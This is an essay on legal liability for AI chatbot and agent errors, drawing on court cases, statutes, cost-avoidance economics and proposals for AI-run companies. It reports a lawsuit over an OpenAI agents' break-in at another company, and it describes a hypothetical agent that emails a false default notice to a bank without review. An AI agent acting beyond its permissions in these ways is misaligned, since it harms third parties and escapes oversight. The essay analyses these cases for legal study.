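A lawyer has training, a licence to lose and a client who is paying for the checking. The most embarrassing mistake, citing a case that doesn't exist, is easy to catch. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, has a free website that shows whether a cited case exists. Its software for developers can check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million others. A lawyer who skips this step has little excuse, whatever the chatbot's developer did wrong.

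Anyone can use the same website, so the rule is not absurd for laypeople either. Rule 11 covers people who represent themselves, and an invented case wastes just as much of their opponents' time. But finding a case shows only that it exists. The reader must still work out whether it supports the argument and whether a later court has overturned it. Services that track overturned cases usually require a paid subscription, and many people use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

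Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, make a similar point about users in general. A person who knows little about a subject can still ask a model for primary sources and opposing arguments, but will find it harder to tell whether these precautions worked. For example, a citation may look right when the source says something else. They conclude that when users lack knowledge, more of the burden should fall on system design, including showing sources so that people can inspect them. Their argument is ethical, and they do not measure how often laypeople miss errors.

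Judges already seem to treat lawyers and self-represented people differently. Charlotin's database listed 50 decisions dated between 22 April and 6 May 2026. Eighteen involved lawyers, and the database recorded a monetary penalty in nine of those. It recorded none in the 28 decisions about self-represented people. Most of them received a warning, though some had a motion struck out or lost the argument that the invented case was meant to support. The sample covers only two weeks, and the lawyers may have behaved worse.

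If a court excuses a layperson who cites an invented precedent, and the developer isn't a party to the case, the opponent bears the cost of responding to the citation.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A business that puts a chatbot on its own website is in a different position from either kind of user. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt followed the chatbot's advice, and the airline refused him a refund.

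Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

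Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada had not explained what it did to make the chatbot accurate. It argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

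Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was an independent actor, so that the airline, as deployer, would not have to answer for it. This is almost the opposite of calling the chatbot a tool. If Rivers had accepted the suggestion, Moffatt could have claimed only against software that had no assets. Calling the chatbot a tool would have helped Moffatt, because it was plainly the airline's tool and not his.

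The Air Canada decision is well known, although it is a small-claims ruling that binds no court. The chatbot's error may not have been a hallucination. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal received no evidence of how the chatbot worked. If someone at Air Canada had typed the wrong sentence into a script, the airline could have corrected it in minutes. A deployer using another company's language model cannot remove every possible mistake so easily, but it can restrict the system to its published policies or send refund questions to an employee.

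Later rulings elsewhere support parts of the reasoning. The Munich and Hamburg courts also refused to let companies disown what their systems had published, and did not require the claimants to prove carelessness. The Hangzhou court set a limit, holding that a chatbot's offer of money did not bind the company. That ruling is compatible with the result in Moffatt's case, because a refund within 90 days sounds like an ordinary airline policy, whereas few companies would offer 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus. Moffatt's claim was also based on a careless statement, so he did not need to show that the chatbot could make a contract.

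This leaves open whether a deployer can recover the money from the company that built the model. That question did not matter to Moffatt, because he had dealt only with Air Canada.

### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre used ChatGPT directly, with no deployer between her and OpenAI. The insurer Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay for what she did with ChatGPT's help. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped her with 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements in her old case, and that a new lawsuit followed. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that all but $300,000 of the money Nippon seeks is punitive damages.

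OpenAI argues that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool, which applies the reasoning of the lawyer cases to someone without a lawyer's training. The argument is somewhat persuasive because the judge in Dela Torre's cases could strike out baseless motions and order a persistent litigant to stop.

The claim about practising law without a licence depends on what sort of help ChatGPT gave. Illinois lets people represent themselves and use a book of legal forms. But Kalish points out that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same advice would clearly have broken the law. OpenAI wants the court to treat ChatGPT as closer to the book. Nippon can answer that ChatGPT, unlike a book, read a lawyer's letter and told his client that he had misled her.

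Nippon may have sued OpenAI under the wrong statute. A 1917 Illinois law specifically forbids corporations to provide legal services, and Kalish calls it the obvious fit. Nippon instead used an older law written for unlicensed individuals, which makes it easier for OpenAI to reply that ChatGPT "is not a person".

Nippon Life's claim for interference with a contract requires showing that OpenAI knew of the settlement. Nippon alleges that OpenAI knew what Dela Torre was doing because it uses automated systems and human reviewers to monitor conversations. This argument seems weak, since a company can scan millions of chats for abuse without learning the terms of one disability settlement. Nippon would need evidence that a person or a specific alert had flagged her conversation.

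The complaint also relies on OpenAI's usage policy change of 29 October 2025, which Nippon says banned tailored legal advice for the first time. Nippon takes this as a sign that OpenAI had previously allowed such advice. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later precaution to prove earlier fault, because doing so could discourage companies from improving their products. The change may still be admissible for other purposes, such as showing that a ban was feasible.

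Another court has called AI programs "tools, not persons", but for a different reason. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case that the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes, the defendants wanted to see what a self-represented opponent had written with ChatGPT. The judge refused, reasoning that giving notes to the program was like dictating them to a word processor, so she had not disclosed them to an outsider. He did not have to decide who was responsible for a false answer, so a developer that quotes the phrase in a liability case would be overstating the ruling.

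*Nippon Life* is also an awkward test of how far a layperson can rely on a chatbot. Before she asked ChatGPT, Dela Torre's own lawyer had told her the case was closed, so she already had better advice. Only one of the alleged errors is a fabricated citation, and much of Nippon's expense came from motions she chose to file. Still, Nippon incurred these costs without using ChatGPT or agreeing to its terms. As of October 2026, no judge had ruled on the tool argument.

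### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should usually fall on whoever could have avoided them at the lowest cost. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi's approach compares the precautions open to different parties, unlike the Learned Hand test, which is a test of whether one party's precaution was worth taking.

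An example with invented numbers illustrates the comparison. A chatbot gives 10 million answers a year about people other than its users, and 2,000 of them contain an error that costs someone $3,000. The harm totals $6 million, or 60 cents per answer. Checking an answer costs the user $1 and catches any error. The developer can instead spend $4 million on a fix that removes 80% of the errors, which would prevent $4.8 million of harm and leave $1.2 million.

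If users must pay for the harm, they will not check outputs, because each check costs $1 and saves them only 60 cents on average. The developer will have no legal reason to install the fix, so all $6 million of harm will still happen. If the developer must pay, it will install the fix, spending $4 million to prevent $4.8 million of harm. The fix and the remaining $1.2 million of harm together cost $5.2 million, which is less than $6 million. The developer is therefore the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

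Now suppose each answer comes with a link to the relevant court record, and checking costs five cents. If users are liable, they will check every answer, at a total cost of $500,000, and prevent all the harm. Otherwise, they have no financial reason to click the link.

| Who must pay for the harm | Result if a check costs $1 | Result if a check costs 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No one takes care; total cost $6 million | No one takes care; total cost $6 million |
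| Users | No one takes care; total cost $6 million | Users check; total cost $0.5 million |
| Developer | Developer installs the fix; total cost $5.2 million | Developer installs the fix; total cost $5.2 million |
| Users and developer, half each | No one takes care; total cost $6 million | Users check; total cost $0.5 million |

An equal split can fail to prevent harm, as the last row shows. When each check costs $1, a developer that pays for half the harm saves only $2.4 million by installing a $4 million fix, so it doesn't install it, and users don't check either. A court can avoid this by dividing the loss according to fault, based on what each side should have done. A developer that skipped a worthwhile fix will then bear most or all of the loss.

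The model assumes that a check always catches the error. A five-cent check is worthwhile only if it catches more than one in twelve errors. A lawyer who looks up case names easily exceeds that rate for invented precedents, but a layperson who reads a real judgment and misunderstands it may not. The cheapest avoider can therefore depend on who reads the answer, and a developer that markets legal help to the public should expect users for whom checking is expensive.

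A developer can also make outputs easier or harder to check. If it hides its sources, users are less able to do the checking that its terms of use assign to them. The developer has a better argument that users should have checked if it shows the relevant source passage beside each claim.

In Moffatt's case, Air Canada was clearly the party that could most easily have prevented the error. It knew its own refund policy and could correct the chatbot once, whereas every grieving passenger would have had to check the chatbot's answer against the policy page. A deployer will often be the party that can most easily prevent false statements about its own business. This is less likely for a model's general tendency to invent facts, which only the developer can train out.

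### People who cannot bargain

If false answers harmed only the people who asked for them, the market might correct some of the errors without lawsuits. In the example with $1 checks, the fix prevents 48 cents of harm per answer and costs 40 cents. Users who understood the risk would pay the developer an extra 40 cents per answer for a safer chatbot. They could also buy a rival product or ask for a contract with a guarantee.

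The builder in the earlier example isn't a customer, so he cannot pay for the safer version or threaten to leave. The homeowner has little reason to pay on his behalf, because she can hire someone else. He may not know that the chatbot has mentioned him. Nippon Life had a contract with Dela Torre but none with OpenAI, and it had no say in how ChatGPT would respond to her.

Liability can give the developer the reason to prevent harm to third parties that the price does not, as long as victims find out what harmed them. Suppose the developer must pay in full, but half the people it harms never discover why they lost the job. The developer then expects to pay for only half the harm, and the $4 million fix again saves it just $2.4 million. This is a reason to doubt that lawsuits alone will protect affected third parties, even under a rule that favours them.

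The claim that users should always check AI outputs calls for caution, because the person who could check is usually not the person harmed if nobody does. Courts and licensing bodies can penalize a law firm that fails to check, but nobody fines a homeowner who believes a false accusation against a builder and quietly hires another.

### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity can shift a loss from the party a court holds liable to another party. Large AI vendors indemnify some business customers, but the best-known indemnities, from companies such as Microsoft and Google, cover claims over copyright and other intellectual property. So if an AI system misleads a customer about a refund, the deployer would normally bear the loss itself unless it had negotiated a broader indemnity.

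An indemnity can also shift the developer's losses to users, as some consumer terms do. In the example, this would undo much of the benefit of making the developer liable. A developer that could collect the whole $6 million from users would lose its reason to spend $4 million on the fix, though in practice most users could not pay.

Insurance usually spreads such losses, but insurers have begun to limit this cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

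These exclusions do not change who is liable, but they can change who pays. A small company that deploys a chatbot may lose a case and lack the money or insurance to pay the judgment. The victim then has a strong reason to pursue the developer, even if the deployer was more careless. Some insurers instead see a business opportunity in covering AI. A policy created by the start-up Armilla and sold through Lloyd's of London covers losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. That could help a deployer whose chatbot gets worse, but perhaps not one whose chatbot makes mistakes at the expected rate.

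Insurers can also make deployers more careful by charging less to cover a chatbot restricted to approved answers. An insurer that excludes all chatbot claims loses this influence.

### Whether the word changes whom people blame

Judges apply legal rules, but juries and the public also have intuitions about blame, and these can depend on how an AI system is described. Epstein, Levine and colleagues studied this effect in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), starting with a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. People disagreed about who deserved credit for it because the group that sold it had relied on other people's code.

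One experiment described an AI to some participants as a tool in an artist's hands and to others as an agent that created the work. Participants given the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who developed the system. The artist's role is comparable to that of a chatbot's user, so calling the AI a tool shifted responsibility from the developer towards the user. This is consistent with OpenAI's choice of words in court having some persuasive effect. But the study was about a picture and predates the chatbots most people have used, so it can't show how a jury would treat a chatbot's false accusation.

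In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Longin, Bahrami and Deroy asked people about drivers who had help from a warning system. Participants regarded both an AI-powered system and a simple mechanical one as mere tools, but they gave only the AI a share of the responsibility. Calling a chatbot a tool may therefore not stop people from holding it partly responsible.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) reported three studies of wrongdoing that involved AI. People who saw a more human-like mind in an AI system were more likely to blame the system itself. Joo also examined whether this reduced blame for the humans involved, especially the company, and warned that businesses might use AI as a scapegoat. Blaming software does not compensate anyone, which was the problem with Air Canada's argument.

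Calling an AI a "tool" can help its developer if listeners then hold the user responsible, and calling it an "agent" can help the deployer if they then blame the machine. When instructing a jury, a judge could reduce both effects by naming the people and companies involved and asking what each could have done.

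## Assigning responsibility when an AI agent acts without review

A judge can ask what each person could have done about a false output only if someone had a chance to intervene. A chatbot gives its user that chance, because the answer stays on a screen until a person acts on it. An AI agent can act on its own mistake and cause harm before anyone knows about the error. If it has wrongly recorded that an invoice is due, it can pay the invoice. If it has wrongly concluded that someone broke a contract, it can email other people about the supposed breach or file a court form.

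### A false accusation sent to a bank

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to manage its suppliers. The agent reads contracts, tracks deliveries and sends emails from the company's address. One contract gives a timber supplier 60 days to deliver from the day the furniture maker approves a sample. The agent misreads the clause and counts from the day the contract was signed. On the 61st day, it emails the supplier's bank, which had guaranteed the order, to say that the supplier has defaulted. The bank withdraws the supplier's credit that afternoon. The supplier cannot pay for its next load of logs and loses $1 million before anyone discovers the mistake.

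The argument that the user should have checked is weak here because the user, the purchasing manager who gave the agent its task, never saw the email. She might find it in a log the next morning, but by then the bank will have acted. She also couldn't read every email in advance. If the agent sends 400 emails a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 20 hours a day, which defeats the purpose of having the agent.

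A duty to check makes more sense earlier, when the company decides what the agent may do alone. Perhaps five of the 400 emails accuse someone of something or go to a bank. Holding those five for approval would take 15 minutes a day and would have given the manager a reason to open the contract. A court can judge from the agent's settings whether the company took this kind of care, without asking why nobody read a particular email.

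Disclaimers also matter less. The bank received a plain statement, with no warning that AI can make mistakes, from a business that ought to know whether its supplier had delivered. Treude found that the terms of AI coding tools treat an agent's acts as the user's own, however little the user supervised them. The developer's terms may well make the furniture maker responsible for the email in the same way, but the supplier never agreed to them.

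A human clerk made a very similar mistake in 1976. The credit-reporting agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student whom the agency paid to read court filings had confused the firm with one of its former employees. The agency usually checked such reports with the business concerned, but did not this time. Greenmoss's president learned of the report from his bank. A jury awarded the firm $350,000, most of it punitive damages, and the US Supreme Court let the award stand in 1985. Because the report was not a matter of public concern, Greenmoss did not have to prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages.

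A default between two private companies is probably not a matter of public concern either, so the timber supplier could rely on the same ruling. It is unclear whether the furniture maker is in a stronger legal position because software, rather than a student, misread the document.

### Software as an instrument

Despite its name, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, called the principal, and the agent's acts can bind the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a widely used summary of this area of American law, states in a comment that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, the legal consequences for its user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned,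 even if neither the user nor the designer expected it.

Treating an AI agent as an instrument can make a company responsible for more than agency law would. Suppose an employee with authority to spend $10,000 signs a contract for $50,000. The employer may not be bound by the contract if the seller had no good reason to think the employee had that authority. A company cannot argue that its fax machine exceeded its authority. If an AI agent is an instrument too, the furniture maker cannot avoid responsibility for the email by showing that it had instructed the agent never to write to banks.

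American law on electronic contracts takes the same approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without an individual's review. Two such programs can make a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. According to the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool of the person who uses it, and that person is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. A federal statute of 2000 likewise prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

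So if the furniture maker's agent orders 10,000 oak boards when the company needs 1,000, the company will usually have to pay for 10,000. Treating the agent as a tool stops the company from using the software's independence as an excuse. The Hangzhou court's ruling on the promise of 100,000 yuan is consistent with this. The court found no sign that the company in that case had used its chatbot to make offers, whereas a company that tells an agent to order timber is using it to make offers.

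A buyer's main way out of a mistaken order is the law of mistake, which may release the buyer if the seller knew that the order was an error. When software makes the contract, a court must decide whose knowledge counts. In 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cancelled seven trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the cancellation broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, the trader on the other side. Because the software followed fixed rules and had no knowledge of its own, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known and expected when he wrote it. That method would be much less useful for a language model, whose developers do not know which contracts it will read.

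The comments to the 1999 act were written for programs that worked within preset instructions, but they say that later ones might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they leave courts room to adapt. The act also doesn't cover the example, because it deals with transactions and an accusation sent to a bank is not a contract. Its reasoning helps the supplier show that the furniture maker made the statement, but the supplier must still prove the rest of a claim in defamation or negligence, including fault.

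### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits the defences available in civil cases to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by showing that its agent is unusually independent.

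The bill was a precaution. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written before the vote, the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming the AI itself, and cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an attempt. According to the analysis, people remain responsible for harm "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use". In the lawsuits over chatbots, developers called their systems tools to shift responsibility to users, whereas the committee used the word to stop both developers and users from shifting it to the AI.

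Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might prevent a defendant from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to *AB 316*, a later analysis by the California Legislature. The final version lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability, raise any other defence, and show that another person or entity was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". One supporter acknowledged that the bill did not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

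In a California court, the furniture maker could not argue that the agent had acted alone. It could argue that the bank should have telephoned the supplier before withdrawing credit, which is reasonable, since one call might have exposed the mistake. It could also argue that the developer had sold an agent that was bad at reading contracts. AB 316 only prevents these parties from assigning a share of the blame to the software; it doesn't decide how to divide the blame among them. A court should also read "person or entity" to exclude the AI, because otherwise a defendant could use the forbidden defence to reduce its share of the fault.

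Foreseeability will probably cause more trouble. The furniture maker could argue that it could not have foreseen this email, which comes close to saying that the agent acted autonomously. American courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, and a company that lets software write to banks about contracts can foresee that the software will misread one. The argument is stronger if the furniture maker had set up the agent only to track deliveries, and the agent found the bank's address and emailed the bank unprompted. Even then, the supplier could ask why delivery-tracking software could email strangers.

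### *Mobley v. Workday*

AB 316 leaves open when a software supplier is responsible for a decision that its customer delegated to the software. The most developed American case on this question concerns job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. He alleges that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

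Federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejected this argument at the dismissal stage. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

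Lin explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the hiring decision. The provider of the email service that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. By contrast, Workday's software allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

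Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells software that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor was not liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be. Lin thought the word "agent" was in the statutes to close this gap, and she saw no reason to treat delegating to software differently from delegating to a person who reads résumés.

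Lin's ruling is compatible with the rule that programs are instruments, because the legal agent in her analysis is Workday, a company. Workday allegedly used the software to do the employers' work. Calling the software a tool would therefore not protect Workday, just as a recruitment firm could not escape liability by pointing to the tools it used.

The timber example contains both of Lin's categories. An email service carried the accusation to the bank, and its provider had no part in the decision to send it. The AI agent decided that the supplier had defaulted and that the bank should know. On Lin's reasoning, the agent's developer is closer to Workday than to the email provider. But the analogy is limited, because discrimination statutes make an employer's agent directly liable and defamation law has no such provision. The supplier could use *Mobley* to answer the developer's claim that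 it merely sold a tool, but would still have to show that the developer did something wrong.

In *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), the legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang generalizes from the case, proposing that a vendor's liability should depend on how much weight its software has in the decision. A database without scores has none, while software that rejects people before any human sees their files has a great deal. Recommendations fall in between, and Chang would look at what recruiters do with them. If recruiters are free to disagree but almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision. The same reasoning would apply to a purchasing manager who approves every accusation without opening the contract.

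The test also distinguishes *Mobley* from *Walters*. Frederick Riehl chose what to ask ChatGPT, read the answer and judged it false, so the decision stayed with him. Nobody at the furniture maker made a comparable judgement. If the furniture maker had downloaded an open model and run the agent itself, Chang would hold the furniture maker responsible, not the model's publisher, because it would not have delegated anything to the publisher by contract.

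Chang overstates the support for the test by citing Lin's orders, a California employment regulation of October 2025 and the claimants' latest complaint as three independent sources that agree. The regulation does define an agent to include someone who exercises an employer's traditional functions through an automated system, but the state finalised it after Lin's ruling. The claimants' lawyers were trying to satisfy Lin when they wrote the complaint.

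Lin's ruling was also only partly in Mobley's favour. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because intent requires more than knowing that software has unequal effects. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants across the country. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

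The case is still some way from a decision on the facts. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims that Mobley and others had added, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". Evidence of how often employers overrode the software may settle whether it made those decisions.

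### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in its agents carried out at another company in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or oversight, and that the harm was therefore "entirely foreseeable". It dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

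The complaint focuses on people's earlier choices about testing and monitoring, which avoids the question of what the agents wanted or decided. The timber supplier would similarly focus on the permissions that the furniture maker gave its agent. If a court accepts this approach, a company's own warnings that its agents behave unpredictably could be used against it as evidence that it foresaw trouble.

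The state relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. Governments have used nuisance law against polluters and, with mixed success, against makers of lead paint and opioids. Under it, a court can order a company to remove a danger without waiting for each victim to prove a loss. This could help against an agent that harms many people slightly, though a single false email to a bank would not qualify as a public nuisance.

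The case is new, and no court has tested the allegations. It also concerns a security incident and OpenAI's own statements, so even a complete win for the state would not establish that a developer is liable when an agent sends a false accusation.

### Judging the company or judging the mistake

Scholars disagree more about what a victim should have to prove than about whether someone should be responsible for an AI agent's actions. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against making AI systems legal persons, which the European Parliament had suggested considering for advanced robots. They mainly feared that people would use an AI system's legal personhood to avoid liability themselves. A machine has no interest in avoiding punishment, and a victim who wins a judgment against it may find that it owns nothing.

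The International Tin Council is a precedent for the danger. Governments set it up to stabilise the price of tin, and it ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person and that its member governments did not have to pay its creditors.

On this view, the email is the furniture maker's own, which gives the supplier the considerable advantage of having a real company to sue. But the supplier still has to prove that the furniture maker was at fault, and the furniture maker could answer that it had bought a well-regarded agent, tested it and set sensible limits.

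In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin regard AI programs as things that people and companies use. They argue that because these programs have no intentions, the law should apply objective standards, either by assuming that a program intended the foreseeable results of its actions or by judging whether its conduct was reasonable. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

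A court can still apply an objective standard to either the furniture maker's decision to use the AI agent or the agent's misreading of the contract, and the choice may decide the supplier's case. Suppose human clerks misread one contract in 200, and the agent misreads one in 2,000. Over 10,000 contracts, the clerks would make 50 mistakes and the agent five. If the court judges the decision to use the agent, it would find that decision plainly reasonable, and the five victims may recover nothing. If the court judges the misreading, it asks whether a careful clerk would have made the same mistake. A careful clerk would have noticed that the 60 days ran from approval of the sample, so the supplier would win.

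Judging the misreading itself would treat a company that uses an AI agent roughly as the law already treats employers. An employer generally pays for an employee's carelessness at work even if it chose and supervised the employee well, as Dun & Bradstreet did for its student's mistake. The same rule for AI agents would not discourage the furniture maker from using an agent that is more accurate than its clerks. If every mistake is careless and costs $100,000, the company pays $5 million for the clerks' 50 mistakes and $500,000 for the agent's five. Judging only the company's decision to use the agent creates a worse incentive, because even an agent that made 50 mistakes might be cheaper than clerks. The company would no longer have to pay for mistakes it could not reasonably have prevented.

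The comparison with employees is less helpful in deciding which company is the employer. Under the Restatement, an agent counts as an employee only if the principal has the right to direct how the work is done. Chang points out that a customer keeps some control over a vendor's software, since it can reconfigure features, audit results, override decisions or end the contract. The furniture maker can do all of these things, but only the developer can change how the model reads a clause. The simplest rule for the supplier would let it recover from the furniture maker, which deployed the agent, and leave the furniture maker to claim against the developer. But if the developer's terms cap that claim at a few hundred dollars, the company best able to fix the fault will have little financial reason to do so.

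Strict liability would go further and make the furniture maker pay even if the clause was ambiguous enough for a careful clerk to misread. The argument for this is that the company chose to automate, benefits from the savings and can insure, while the supplier had no choice. Defamation law once imposed strict liability. In 1974 the US Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability without fault for defaming a private person, but it has not settled whether the ban extends to purely private matters such as a customer's credit.

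A company that had to pay for every honest error might stop warning banks about borrowers who really have defaulted, and banks benefit from those warnings. This objection is somewhat weaker when an AI agent sends the warnings, because the company could keep sending them and have a person approve each one. In most cases, the employer's standard seems a better compromise. It compensates the supplier for a mistake that a careful person would have avoided, without requiring anyone to explain what happened inside the model.

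### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

A different proposal would give the agent's business a legal identity. In July 2026, John Nay, founder of the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, described a new kind of firm called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. An AI agent would manage the firm's daily affairs. The AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It would have a single owner, called its member.

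The owner would have to pay the AIC's debts only if the owner gave it too little capital or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. A state committee would choose the participants for a 30-month trial and could suspend them. Each AIC would have to log its activities and tell the businesses it dealt with that it was a test entity. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is coming anyway, and that unless the law provides for it, it will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

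If the furniture maker were itself an AIC, the supplier could easily prove fault. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026) would have courts presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its abilities and training. The agent had the contract, so the court would presume that the AIC knew the true deadline. It would also presume that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, such as the loss of credit. American defamation law is far more demanding, since under *Sullivan* a company's files do not by themselves prove what its staff knew.

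Collecting the money would be harder. The draft lets the secretary of state set the minimum capital. If the minimum were $250,000 and the AIC owned little else, the supplier could recover at most about a quarter of its $1 million loss. The owner would not have to cover the rest unless an exception applied. But the draft preserves a participant's liability for its own acts and omissions, so the supplier might argue that the owner was careless in launching an agent that could write to banks unsupervised. How well the shield protected owners would depend largely on how often that argument succeeded.

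The required disclosures would help only some of those at risk. The supplier would have known it was trading with a company run by AI, and could have asked for a guarantee or payment in advance. But the bank might have had no dealings with the AIC before the email arrived, and the draft's duties to inform are aimed at businesses that transact with it.

Jenkins (2026), a corporate lawyer, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI from liability, and reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the proposed legal form would protect them as intended. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the plan's two public advocates are the official who would run the trial and the founder of the firm leading its development. The bill has not yet reached the legislature, and Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects it to be introduced in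 2027.

The fairest comparison for an AIC may be with existing kinds of company. The furniture maker's owners could already put the agent in an ordinary subsidiary and limit their losses to what it owns, unless a court found that they had abused the arrangement. Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly stop an AI from running such a company without a human in charge. Brensing (2026), who favours legal personhood for autonomous AI, is developing a trial that uses ordinary limited companies in the EU. Compared with a subsidiary that has almost no money, an AIC would offer the timber supplier required capital, a log of what the agent did and an easier case to prove. But the supplier would usually be better off if the furniture maker used the agent in its own name, because all of the furniture maker's assets would then be available to pay for the mistake.

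## Setting duties of truthfulness in advance

The timber supplier in the last example can sue only after its bank has withdrawn its credit, but a legislator can act earlier. Under food hygiene law, for instance, an inspector can close a dirty kitchen before any customer falls ill. Similarly, a regulator could enforce a duty of truthfulness for AI without finding a victim who can prove a loss.

Such duties also affect lawsuits. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence if legislators wrote the statute to prevent that kind of harm. Obeying the statute is usually evidence of care, but it does not excuse a company that should have done more.

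"Truthfulness" can mean several different duties. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a homeowner that a builder has a conviction for fraud. A duty not to lie would cover that answer only if the developer had built the system to deceive, or if the model in some sense registered that the claim was false, so an ordinary hallucination would not breach it. A duty to be accurate would cover the answer whatever caused the error. The developer could meet a duty to signal uncertainty if the chatbot added that it had found no court record. A duty to correct errors would begin when the builder complained. A rule that says only that AI systems must be honest imposes the first of these duties, which protects the builder least.

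### A ban on negligent falsehoods

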